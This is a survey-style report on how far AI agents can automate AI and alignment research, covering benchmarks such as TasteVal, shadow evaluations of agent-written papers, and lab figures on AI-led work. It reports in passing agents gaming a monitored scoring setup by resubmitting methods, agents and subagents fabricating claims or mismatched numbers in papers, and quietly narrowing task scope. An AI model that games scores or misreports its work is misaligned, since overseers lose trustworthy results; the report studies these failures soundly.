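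The agents' ideas were quite conventional. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own answers after filtering out the sycophantic ones, and on power seeking, 95% used a standard technique that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. Both approaches dominate the published research on those failures. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing the literature survey the agents read at the start lowered performance by nearly nine percentage points. Much of their success, like the early gains in the speedrun, came from applying what other people had already worked out.

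Starting an agent from one of the human ideas didn't help, and neither did giving five agents a different idea each. Human directions helped a lot in the April study, but those were broad, while the August ideas were specific proposals. The August agents also used a newer model and shared a literature survey, which may already have supplied the variety that people had to provide in April.

Cheating was rarer here than PostTrainBench might suggest. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases the agent had just resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the winning methods was flagged. These counts include only the cheating that the monitor caught.

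The team also ran a test closer to a laboratory's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. The agent could create training data but couldn't change the training method. With about 2,400 examples, it raised the model's score to 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. That is impressive for so little data, but the agent had been optimizing for that same audit. Anthropic's production training had to address much more than these ten failures, so the seven-point difference doesn't show how close the two models are overall.

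### Problems without an outcome to grade

Wen, Qiu and colleagues call a problem outcome-gradable if measuring the final result is enough to tell whether a method worked. Predicting people's preferences qualifies because the test set contains the correct labels, so nobody needs to follow the agent's reasoning. They say most of today's alignment research isn't outcome-gradable. For example, researchers want to find out what a model knows but doesn't report. If a method makes the model give a different answer, they can't easily tell whether the method revealed what the model knows or just changed its answer.

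*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research done by AI agents could go wrong even if the agents weren't trying to sabotage it. The agents might produce convincing work with a serious mistake that neither they nor their human reviewers noticed, and a laboratory might then wrongly conclude that its next model was safe. Failing to find a solution would be less dangerous, because the laboratory would know it had failed.

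Wen, Qiu and colleagues are more hopeful. They think a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let people train models to do harder-to-grade work too, and that the main human job in alignment research will shift from having ideas to designing evaluations. But calculating a PGR requires correct labels, both to test the strong model and to find out how well it could have done. Without those labels, researchers would have to trust that a method still works because it worked on problems where they could check it.

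Designing the evaluations may also be harder than these experiments suggest. Each trial in the August study took about half an hour of training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and agents could test far fewer ideas in those cases. Other failures may be too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark. The paper proposes a system that would turn a few transcripts of a failure into a realistic test, but somebody would have to notice the failure first.

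## What do AI agents achieve when the score is withheld?

Agents do worse without a score, and how much worse depends on what else they have to work out themselves. In one test, two models still knew what they were trying to improve, and hiding the score roughly halved their efficiency. In another, agents had to decide what would count as an answer to a research question, and experts firmly rejected the papers they wrote.

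Both tests concern research taste, the skill of choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. Nearly all the evidence on research taste comes from 2026, and much of it relies on small samples or AI judges.

### Separating judgment from coding

When an agent does well in something like the speedrun, it's hard to tell whether it chose good experiments or just coded them well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated these skills by splitting the work between two agents. The Researcher, which was the model being tested, could only describe experiments in words. The Coder, which always ran on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results without offering advice. The Researcher then designed the next experiment, and this continued until the experiments had used 40 hours on one H100 GPU.

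The benchmark has eight tasks, on subjects such as choosing pretraining data and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that nobody can train a model on them, but they published one that they didn't use. In it, the Researcher selects 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss across the languages. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and 12 million of Zulu, but both languages count equally. The Researcher therefore has to decide how strictly to filter the Chinese and how many times to repeat the Zulu.

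For comparison, 24 human experts directed the same Coder under the same limits. They had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and they couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt was used as the human baseline.

The main measure, the *compute multiplier*, is the GPU time the best human attempt needed to reach a score divided by the time the model needed to reach the same score. If the human took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model ends its 40 hours with a score the human reached in 10, the multiplier is 0.25. The last column below compares only the final scores, on a scale where a deliberately naive solution gets 0 and the best human attempt gets 1.

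| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.05–0.24 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

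Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks, but its multiplier hardly changes if every model is scored on the other seven.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since each model's figure averages six runs per task while the human figure is the best of about three. Opus 5.5 also cost $282 per run, including the GPU and all the other agents, compared with $9,123 for an expert. But the 40 hours cover only experiments, so a model can spend additional time thinking between them, as long as the whole run takes no more than 120 hours.

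Splitting the work doesn't seem to have held the models back. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself, its multiplier was 0.80, almost the same as the 0.84 it got with a separate Coder.

### Hiding the score

All of these results come from work that can be scored. After every submission, the Researcher saw a score calculated on a validation set. The final score came from separate data of the same kind, so improving the validation score would usually improve the final score.

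To find out how much the models relied on this feedback, Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks. The Researcher no longer had the validation set, its scores or the scoring program. The instructions mentioned a hidden score but didn't explain how it was calculated.

| Model | Multiplier with the score | Multiplier without it | Share kept (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% (19–104%) |
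| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% (13–110%) |

A multiplier of 0.54 means the best human would need about 22 hours to match what Opus 5 did in 40. For Opus 4.5, the human would need a little over two hours.

Neither drop is statistically significant, because both intervals include 100% (no drop). Withholding the score probably does cause a drop, since it would be odd if it made no difference, but the size of the drop is very uncertain.

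The human experts still had access to their score. If hiding it had doubled the compute they needed, the multiplier for Opus 5 would have been about 1.08, nearly unchanged. The test therefore shows roughly how much the score helps a model, but not whether people cope better than models without one.

Both models built their own scorers in almost every run. Opus 5 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden data was. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the final score poorly. Newer models thus seem better at making up for a missing metric.

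But the messy tasks were still far from open research. The problem was fixed in advance, a single number defined success, and Jaffe and Sherburn avoided making the instructions so vague that the result would depend on luck.

### Combining known methods

Jaffe and Sherburn also had Claude Fable 5 search the literature and sort 540 final submissions from 18 models into four classes by originality. A *tuned* solution follows an existing recipe, and a *composed* one combines published parts that nobody had put together before. A *modified* solution changes the structure of at least one part, and an *invented* one contains a part that doesn't exist in the literature.

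None of the 540 solutions was invented. Tuned solutions were most common in weak runs, and composed ones in runs with a multiplier of 0.5 or more. A search through about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the best runs also found no inventions.

The experts didn't invent anything either, so this doesn't show that models can't. The experts' submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Forty GPU-hours may be too little for anyone to develop a new method, or these tasks may not reward one. The result is consistent with the speedrun, where agents have set records by recombining known methods.

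People were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. People usually tested one change at a time, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom cancelled one because the idea looked bad. The models' advantage in compute therefore can't come from more careful statistics, but it may come from choosing more promising experiments.

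### Two research questions with no target

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents neither a score nor a target. In their *shadow evaluation*, an agent works on the research question from a paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors review its work. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question. The team's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* credits the idea to coauthors at the UK AI Security Institute.

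They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first was about whether a language model's personality traits can be treated as positions in a space and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. Its goal was to detect when new data differs from the old in a way that makes the model less accurate, without using the correct answers or raising false alarms over harmless changes.

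For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to produce a paper good enough for NeurIPS. It had six days, rented GPUs, internet access and $3,000 to spend on the model.

The agents repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. Nine of the 11 project collaborators who answered a survey question about this beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix. The original authors were impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. But they rated the personality paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6 ("strong reject").

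The agents thus found reasonable hypotheses without any hill-climbing, and the trouble came when they tested them.

### Five ways the agents went wrong

First, the agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. The TabPFN agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The other agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait partly by counting words typical of it. David Africa, who reviewed that paper, pointed out that this could be circular.

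The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism. Kirgis and colleagues told them to get feedback from several AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. That reviewer never recommended acceptance in any round of revision and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but didn't look for a stronger experiment or another way to frame the question. Africa noticed that one agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

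A third problem was that the agents didn't start again when an approach failed. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent the rest of the six days on a paper arguing that the goal was unreachable. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

They also managed their resources badly. Both spent less than half of their model budget, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its reviewer. They also forgot instructions as the days went by. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, which would have been grounds for rejection without review.

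The AI reviewers are cheap and automatic, but their verdicts were a poor substitute for the missing score. A reviewer that gives draft after draft a "weak reject" doesn't show the agent which changes are helping. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. And since both papers were bad, nobody knows whether these reviewers would have recognized a good one.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether their setup was to blame for the first agent's results. The first agent had left money unspent, but the new one spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours remaining, because it tried one hypothesis after another before testing any at a larger scale. It found a real dataset that had changed over time, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But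 the team judged that its experiments were still too small and contributed nothing new.

### How much two rejections can show

Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. Both were ambitious empirical projects, so agents might do better on the more incremental questions that labs often face.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Conference reviews are also noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. But bias and noise probably don't explain these verdicts. Anyone can check that the personality paper's main text had no charts of results and cited 16 works, while the original paper had 15 figures and cited 52. The AI reviewer that saw only the PDF also rejected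 both papers, though less harshly.

The team discloses its own views as a further source of bias. Some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon, and they chose the papers, designed the setup and interpreted the logs. The team released the reviews and as many of the logs as it could so that others can check its work.

The most important gap in the test is that no human researcher tried to answer these questions in six days. The original research took months and used far more GPU time. The agents fell short of the standard for a good conference paper, but the test doesn't show how they compare with a person given the same deadline.

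This helps to explain why Opus 4.8 nearly matched the best human attempts on TasteVal, yet wrote both of the rejected papers. TasteVal compares a model with people who had the same 40 GPU-hours, while a shadow evaluation compares it with finished research.

The tasks also differ in what an agent can conclude from a failed idea, and this difference probably matters more. In TasteVal, a failed idea lowers the score or leaves it unchanged, and the agent can go back to its best version. The TabPFN agent had no best version to return to, and had to decide whether six failures meant that the goal was impossible or that it should try a seventh idea. Hiding the score in TasteVal cut the models' efficiency by about half, but they still had a clear goal. Deciding what would settle the question may therefore be a larger part of the difficulty of open research than working without a score.

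### Newer models on open questions

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. The closest published test of newer models is in computational science. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. About half of the 15 proposals had no single number to improve. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate.

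Each scientist listed the conditions that a good follow-up paper must meet, and the agents could read them before starting. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, with no time limit. None of the 135 papers met every condition.

The judge failed most of the papers, 114 in all, on honesty because each had at least one serious fault, such as a claim about work the agent had never done or a number that didn't match its logs. GPT-6 Astra passed this check on 11 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed it. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no attempt to misrepresent results in their agents' final papers, although some subagents had made false reports that the main agent caught.

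The difference may partly reflect how strict the check was, since one failed item was enough to fail a paper. On a 30-item check, for example, an agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each item would pass all of them only 21% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, which did best, was also the judge, and a model may be lenient towards its own work. The test has no human baseline, so it's unclear how many scientists would have passed.

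Still, Lee and colleagues describe weaknesses much like those in the shadow evaluations. The agents checked their own work too leniently, seldom went back far enough after a failure, and quietly reduced the scope of the task. They had a written list of what the paper needed, so an unclear standard can't be the whole explanation.

Unlike these tests, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) had agents choose the problem, which many people consider the most important part of taste. Two AI models then reviewed the five resulting papers. Gemini 4 Argon rated all five good enough for a workshop, which has a lower bar than a main conference. The other reviewer, Muse Wonder, was stricter and never recommended a paper for the main conference. The two models rated correctness at 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5, but novelty at only 3.0 and 2.2. In 19 of 20 reviews, they marked the main answer as partly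 predictable from the study's design. This suggests that the agents chose safe questions, but the evidence is weak because there were only five papers and no human experts graded them.

### Choosing the next step in a real project

Anthropic tested a smaller kind of judgment, using its staff's everyday work. It took sessions from early 2026 in which researchers had used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a point where the researcher took a detour that delayed the solution. It then gave various Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

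Across 129 such moments, the judge preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 64%.

Anthropic picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so even a mediocre suggestion had a good chance of being better. The result therefore doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the researchers. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the researchers' choices only as a fixed baseline for comparing models.

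At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models only about 20% of the time, according to a footnote. If every moment in a project belonged to one of these two groups, and researchers went astray a quarter of the time, the judge would prefer the model in 0.25 × 64% + 0.75 × 20% = 31% of cases. It would prefer the model more than half the time only if researchers went astray more than about two-thirds of the time. This calculation is rough, since many moments fall between the two groups and the 20% isn't specific to Mythos Preview. But it suggests that replacing the researcher's choices with the model's at every step would have made the work worse.

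A model could still help at moments when a person is about to make a mistake, but nobody knows at the time which moments those are. Someone would have to judge when to take the model's advice, which also requires taste.

The judge's verdicts are also weak evidence, because it only read the suggestions and nobody tested them. It also saw how the session ended, so it may have favored suggestions that resembled the eventual solution, even if there was little reason to try them at the time. As a Claude model, it may also have favored the writing style of other Claude models. The 20% result is some evidence against this, because a judge that simply favored Claude would have preferred it more often.

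### Is research taste improving?

Agents are probably improving, although the tests give different rates. The rise from 51% to 64% in Anthropic's comparison, which used 129 moments, is about twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be just luck. Anthropic used the same judge and the same moments for each model, which makes the comparison fairer between models than between models and people.

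TasteVal has a much longer record, and its two measures show different trends. The compute multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Jaffe and Sherburn also use this trend in forecasts of AI progress. But the models' final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

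Part of the explanation may be that progress on a task slows down as a run goes on. Suppose the best human attempt takes 40 hours but reaches 95% of its final score after 15. A model that finishes at 95% has a multiplier of 15/40, or 0.375, and one that finishes at 100% has a multiplier of 1. A 5% better result thus makes the multiplier 2.7 times as large. In the actual results, the final score rose by 13% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, while the multiplier also became 2.7 times as large. "Twice the taste every three months" therefore exaggerates how much better the results are getting.

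Models seem to be slowly improving at one part of research taste, which is predicting how an experiment will turn out. A researcher who can predict the result doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results in the same run. The models have closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by about October 2030.

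More thinking also helps. When Opus 5 had to keep reasoning while its experiments ran, it started writing down numerical predictions and deciding in advance when to stop a failing run. It was 1.38 times as efficient but cost 53% more, and the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no improvement. Kirgis and colleagues likewise got better literature reviews and clearer papers by increasing the model's reasoning, but the agents still made the same kinds of mistakes. The researchers doubt that more time would have helped, since the agents left time and money unused.

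## How much of a frontier laboratory's work could a scorer grade?

A scorer could probably grade most of the separate steps in a frontier laboratory's work, such as writing code and running experiments, but far fewer of the decisions about which steps to take. The evidence is indirect, because no laboratory appears to have published a count of its scorable work. Companies have published figures on how much of the work AI does, but these don't measure how much of it a scorer could grade.

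### The case that most progress is routine

Clark describes AI progress as a cycle in which researchers scale up some part of a system that works well, such as the amount of training data, find an engineering fix when something breaks, and scale up again. He thinks this rarely takes surprising insights. He says much other research consists of repeating an experiment with different settings. Intuition helps people pick the settings, but a program can pick them too, as in neural architecture search, an older method that automatically tests many network designs. Clark doubts that AI can invent radical new ideas yet, but he expects it to be able to improve itself without them, though more slowly.

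Anthropic describes the same cycle and calls it "exactly the kind of workflow Claude now excels at". It believes the pace of large-scale research depends mostly on how many experiments a laboratory can run and how soon it gets the results. In one of its scenarios, Claude does everything except set the direction, and setting the direction is a "single-digit fraction" of the work. Anthropic offers no measurement to support that figure.

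These two opinions are not independent, because Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-wrote *When AI builds itself* with his colleague Marina Favaro. Both pieces use Edison's line about genius being 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. Clark and Favaro know the work from the inside, which counts in their favour, but their company sells the system they describe.

Both pieces claim that most of the work is incremental and that AI can do much of it, though Clark says it isn't clear how much of the research AI can automate, as opposed to the engineering. Neither claims that a program could grade most of the work. That would take a further argument, because work can be incremental without being easy to score.

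### A single number for pretraining

Pretraining is the best support for that argument. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes that the company has measured pretraining progress in nearly the same way for years, by tracking perplexity. The logarithm of perplexity is the validation loss, so OpenAI's main measure of pretraining is the same kind of number that speedrun contestants try to lower.

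GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that solved open problems in mathematics about 0.76, where lower is better. If these scores are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki attributes most of the new abilities that appeared between these models to progress on this score. If he is right, a program can grade the result of a very large part of a laboratory's effort, although it needs a trained model to do so.

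Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity leaves out a lot. It doesn't show in advance which abilities a lower loss will bring, and it doesn't capture improvements made outside pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, greatly increased what models could do without lowering their perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning models.

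Other metrics, such as mathematics benchmarks, could measure those gains. But Pachocki writes that GPT-4's skill at using written-out reasoning motivated the later development of reasoning models, and he doesn't cite a benchmark score as the reason. Somebody had to notice that skill and decide it was worth pursuing.

The loss of OpenAI's models fell steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investments in compute, and less to automation, though he says AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. He also says deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years. They could measure loss throughout, so having the metric wasn't enough to lead them to those insights.

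### When something breaks

Fixing what breaks is incremental by any standard, but whether a program can grade the fix depends on what broke.

Anthropic describes a task that was easy to grade automatically. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with little explanation. Claude tested one environment setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours; a person would normally have needed two to three days. Nobody had to build a scorer, because a job either crashes or it doesn't. This check gives no partial credit, but that hardly matters when there is a list of possible causes to test. If one of 100 settings is the cause, finding it takes at most 100 trials when testing them one by one, or at most seven when each trial tests half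 of the remaining settings.

Now suppose that nothing crashes, but a large run finishes with a loss 0.02 higher than its scaling law predicted. On the curve worked out earlier, making up the difference would take about 35% more compute, so the laboratory wants to know the cause. The data may contain duplicates, the learning rate may have been too high, rounding errors may have built up, or the prediction may have been wrong. A program can calculate the gap, but the gap doesn't show which explanation is right, so somebody has to design a separate test for each one. Tests on a small model may not reproduce the fault, and repeating the large run would cost as much as the original.

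A fix based on a wrong diagnosis can also improve the loss. If rounding errors cause the gap, a lower learning rate may shrink it without removing the errors, which may return in the next, larger model. A hill-climbing agent would keep the change because the score improved. A researcher who wanted to understand the failure would test another prediction of the explanation. For example, if rounding is the cause, the gap should disappear when the model stores its numbers more precisely.

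Anthropic does have an automatic measure for messy work like this. A copy of Claude reads coding sessions and judges whether the agent clearly succeeded without corrections. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. That is good evidence that Claude can do loosely specified work. But the measure depends partly on the engineer, because a mistake that neither the engineer nor the judge notices counts as a success. An agent working alone overnight wouldn't have an engineer's corrections to learn from.

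Anthropic's automated code reviewer has a similar weakness. The company tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. That is useful, because all of those bugs had got past the company's usual checks. But the reviewer would have missed the rest, so its approval is weak evidence that code is safe to use.

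### Decisions that come before the score

In Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations, agents did worst on decisions that aren't a matter of raising a score. A new hypothesis has no result to measure yet. Deciding what evidence would settle a question amounts to choosing the score. Dropping a well-tuned approach for a new one usually gives worse results at first, so a loop that keeps only changes that raise the score would undo the switch.

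Clark could reply that laboratories seldom face such open questions, because much of their work starts with a clear goal, such as a lower loss or a faster kernel. That is a fair reply to a test based on two academic papers, but it is less convincing for the work that led to reasoning models, where researchers had to choose a new goal.

Daniel Paleka gives another reason why a scorer for ideas would be hard to build in his forum post *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*. He writes that finding out which ideas are good "requires sparse empirical outcomes that happen long after the idea is formulated". A researcher who tested four ideas a year, at three months each, would get four results, as many as Karpathy's five-minute loop produces in 20 minutes. Each result is also hard to interpret, since a good idea can fail because of a bug. Paleka also points to the "dark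 matter" of large projects, which would go ungraded even if every listed task had a scorer.

But Paleka doesn't think this prevents AI from speeding up research. He lists tasks that take up much of a researcher's time and that laboratories could train models to do:

- turning instructions into code
- working out what the user really wants
- running experiments and fixing small deployment problems
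- checking code for bugs and suspicious logic
- spotting anomalies in data
- monitoring experiments and raising the alarm when something looks wrong

He believes there are clear ways to produce training examples and rewards for each. For instance, a laboratory could plant known bugs in working code and count how many a model finds. It could also record its researchers at their keyboards and train a model to imitate them, which needs no scorer.

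Paleka and Clark agree that much of a researcher's day consists of tasks AI can learn, and both doubt that AI can yet supply the ideas. Counting tasks can't show how much those ideas matter, because a researcher may choose the wrong direction in an afternoon and waste six months of well-executed work on it.

Setting direction also takes a larger share of the time as the rest of the work gets faster. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, five of which go to setting direction. If agents do the other 95 hours of work 20 times faster, that work takes 4.75 hours, and setting direction takes about half of the project's time. Anthropic already reports something like this. Its staff now generate far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so somebody has to choose among them.

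### What Anthropic and OpenAI have counted

In January 2026, CSET judged that the existing evidence was insufficient to measure or forecast automated AI research. Companies have published more since then. The most detailed figures come from the R&D Automation Index, a prototype Anthropic introduced in September.

According to iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic*, the company examined about 15,000 individual tasks from July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories, 378 of which were specific tasks. Anthropic rated the work on a scale that Epoch AI had developed, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels and gives the results for August:

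| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Less than at AL3, or nothing | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | At least 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution with no human involvement | None |

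The AL3 figure comes from subtracting 26% from the "more than 90%" that Anthropic reports for AL3 and AL4 together.

These figures measure who does the work, so the scorable share can't be calculated from them. Claude may lead the writing of a memo that no program could grade, and an engineer may still hand-tune a kernel that a program could time. The share that Claude leads rose more than 26-fold in six months, from below 1% in February. Better models and a greater willingness to delegate are much more likely causes than a change in the work itself, which can't have become 26 times more scorable in that time.

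The 26% isn't a reliable minimum for the scorable share either. It would be a rough minimum if AI took over scorable work first, which is plausible because laboratories can easily train models on that work. But Claude's rising success on open-ended problems suggests that AI can also take over work that has no scorer.

The ratings are also uncertain. Anthropic used its own models to make them, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges both the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method for such measurements across laboratories. Mint adds that Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents. These records probably miss some of Paleka's dark matter, such as a conversation in which two researchers decide to drop an idea. If people do most of that work, the index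 overstates the share that AI leads.

OpenAI's figures concern a narrower goal. Clark mentions OpenAI's plan to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and that month the company announced in *Research acceleration* that it had succeeded. It defines the intern as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Under OpenAI's definition, somebody must also first turn a research question into a well-defined task, which is the part that Kirgis and colleagues consider hard. OpenAI next aims to build, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

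### Where the hours and the computing go

Data on how researchers spend their time are older and more limited. In Owen's 2024 interviews, coding and debugging took up a large part of a project's hours, which a good scorer for code would have covered.

That is probably no longer true at Anthropic. One employee said in spring 2026 that they hadn't written any code for about five months, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code exaggerate the productivity gain, but it says human code review has already become a bottleneck. A scorer can do part of a review by running the tests, but Anthropic's staff don't fully agree on whether Claude's code is as good as human code. If they can't agree, it would be hard to build a scorer that judges code quality.

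Compute figures are even less informative about how much of the work a scorer could grade. Mint reports that safety accounts for 6% of Anthropic's research compute overall and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research. Those percentages would be the same whether agents used the safety compute on problems with a good metric, such as weak-to-strong supervision, or on problems without one.

### An outside look at Anthropic

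METR came closest to seeing what drives progress inside a laboratory. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty.

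Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by contributing fully autonomously. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, summarized one of METR's conclusions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This fits the view that people still supply something essential, but it doesn't show that they are needed for work that lacks a metric, because the most important contributions may just be the most difficult ones.

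Speedups alone don't show how much of the work depends on judgement. In informal polls, staff said that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If one part of the work became 12 times faster, the rest didn't change and the overall pace doubled, the faster part must have made up about 55% of the original total. But the other 45% could be time spent waiting for training runs as easily as time spent on judgement. Infobae notes that METR considers these polls very weak evidence.

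METR measures progress with an index of benchmarks, and it warns that these cover tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. The index would look the same whether Anthropic's models had improved twice as fast at all tasks or only at scorable ones.

Better evidence exists, but the public can't see it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, lists METR's data, which includes headcount, which staff were credited with progress, and internal documents on autonomous research. Records like these could show whether Anthropic's gains came mostly from routine fixes or from a few people's unusual ideas. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so publishing it might not have settled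 the question.

### Kinds of work against the four properties

The ratings below are the author's assessment, based on the experiments in earlier sections, not measurements. The rows differ greatly in size and importance, so counting them doesn't give the scorable share of a laboratory's work. The last column shows whether a program could choose the better of two attempts soon enough to guide the next one.

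| Work | Cost of one measurement | Delay | Noise | Fidelity | Could a scorer choose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Very low | Seconds | Low | High for one kernel, lower for the whole model | Yes |
| Architecture, optimizer and settings of a small model | Low | Minutes to hours | Moderate | High at that size, uncertain at frontier scale | Yes, at that size |
| Pretraining data | Low to moderate | Hours | Moderate | Moderate, since the best data may depend on model size | Usually |
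| Infrastructure | Moderate | Minutes to days | Moderate | High for speed, low for rare faults | Usually |
| Full-size training run | Very high | Weeks to months | Hard to measure without repeat runs | High for pretraining | Rarely |
| One narrow skill in post-training | Low | Hours | Moderate | Moderate, and lower if agents exploit the test | Yes |
| Overall behaviour of a model | Moderate | Hours to days | High | Low to moderate | Partly |
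| Alignment methods with known right answers | Low | Under an hour to hours | Moderate | High on the test, uncertain on new problems | Yes |
| Alignment problems without known right answers | Varies | Varies | Varies | Unknown | No |
| Finding out why a run failed | Low for a crash, very high for a slightly worse result at full scale | Minutes to months | Low for a crash, otherwise high | High for whether the symptom went away, low for its cause | Sometimes |
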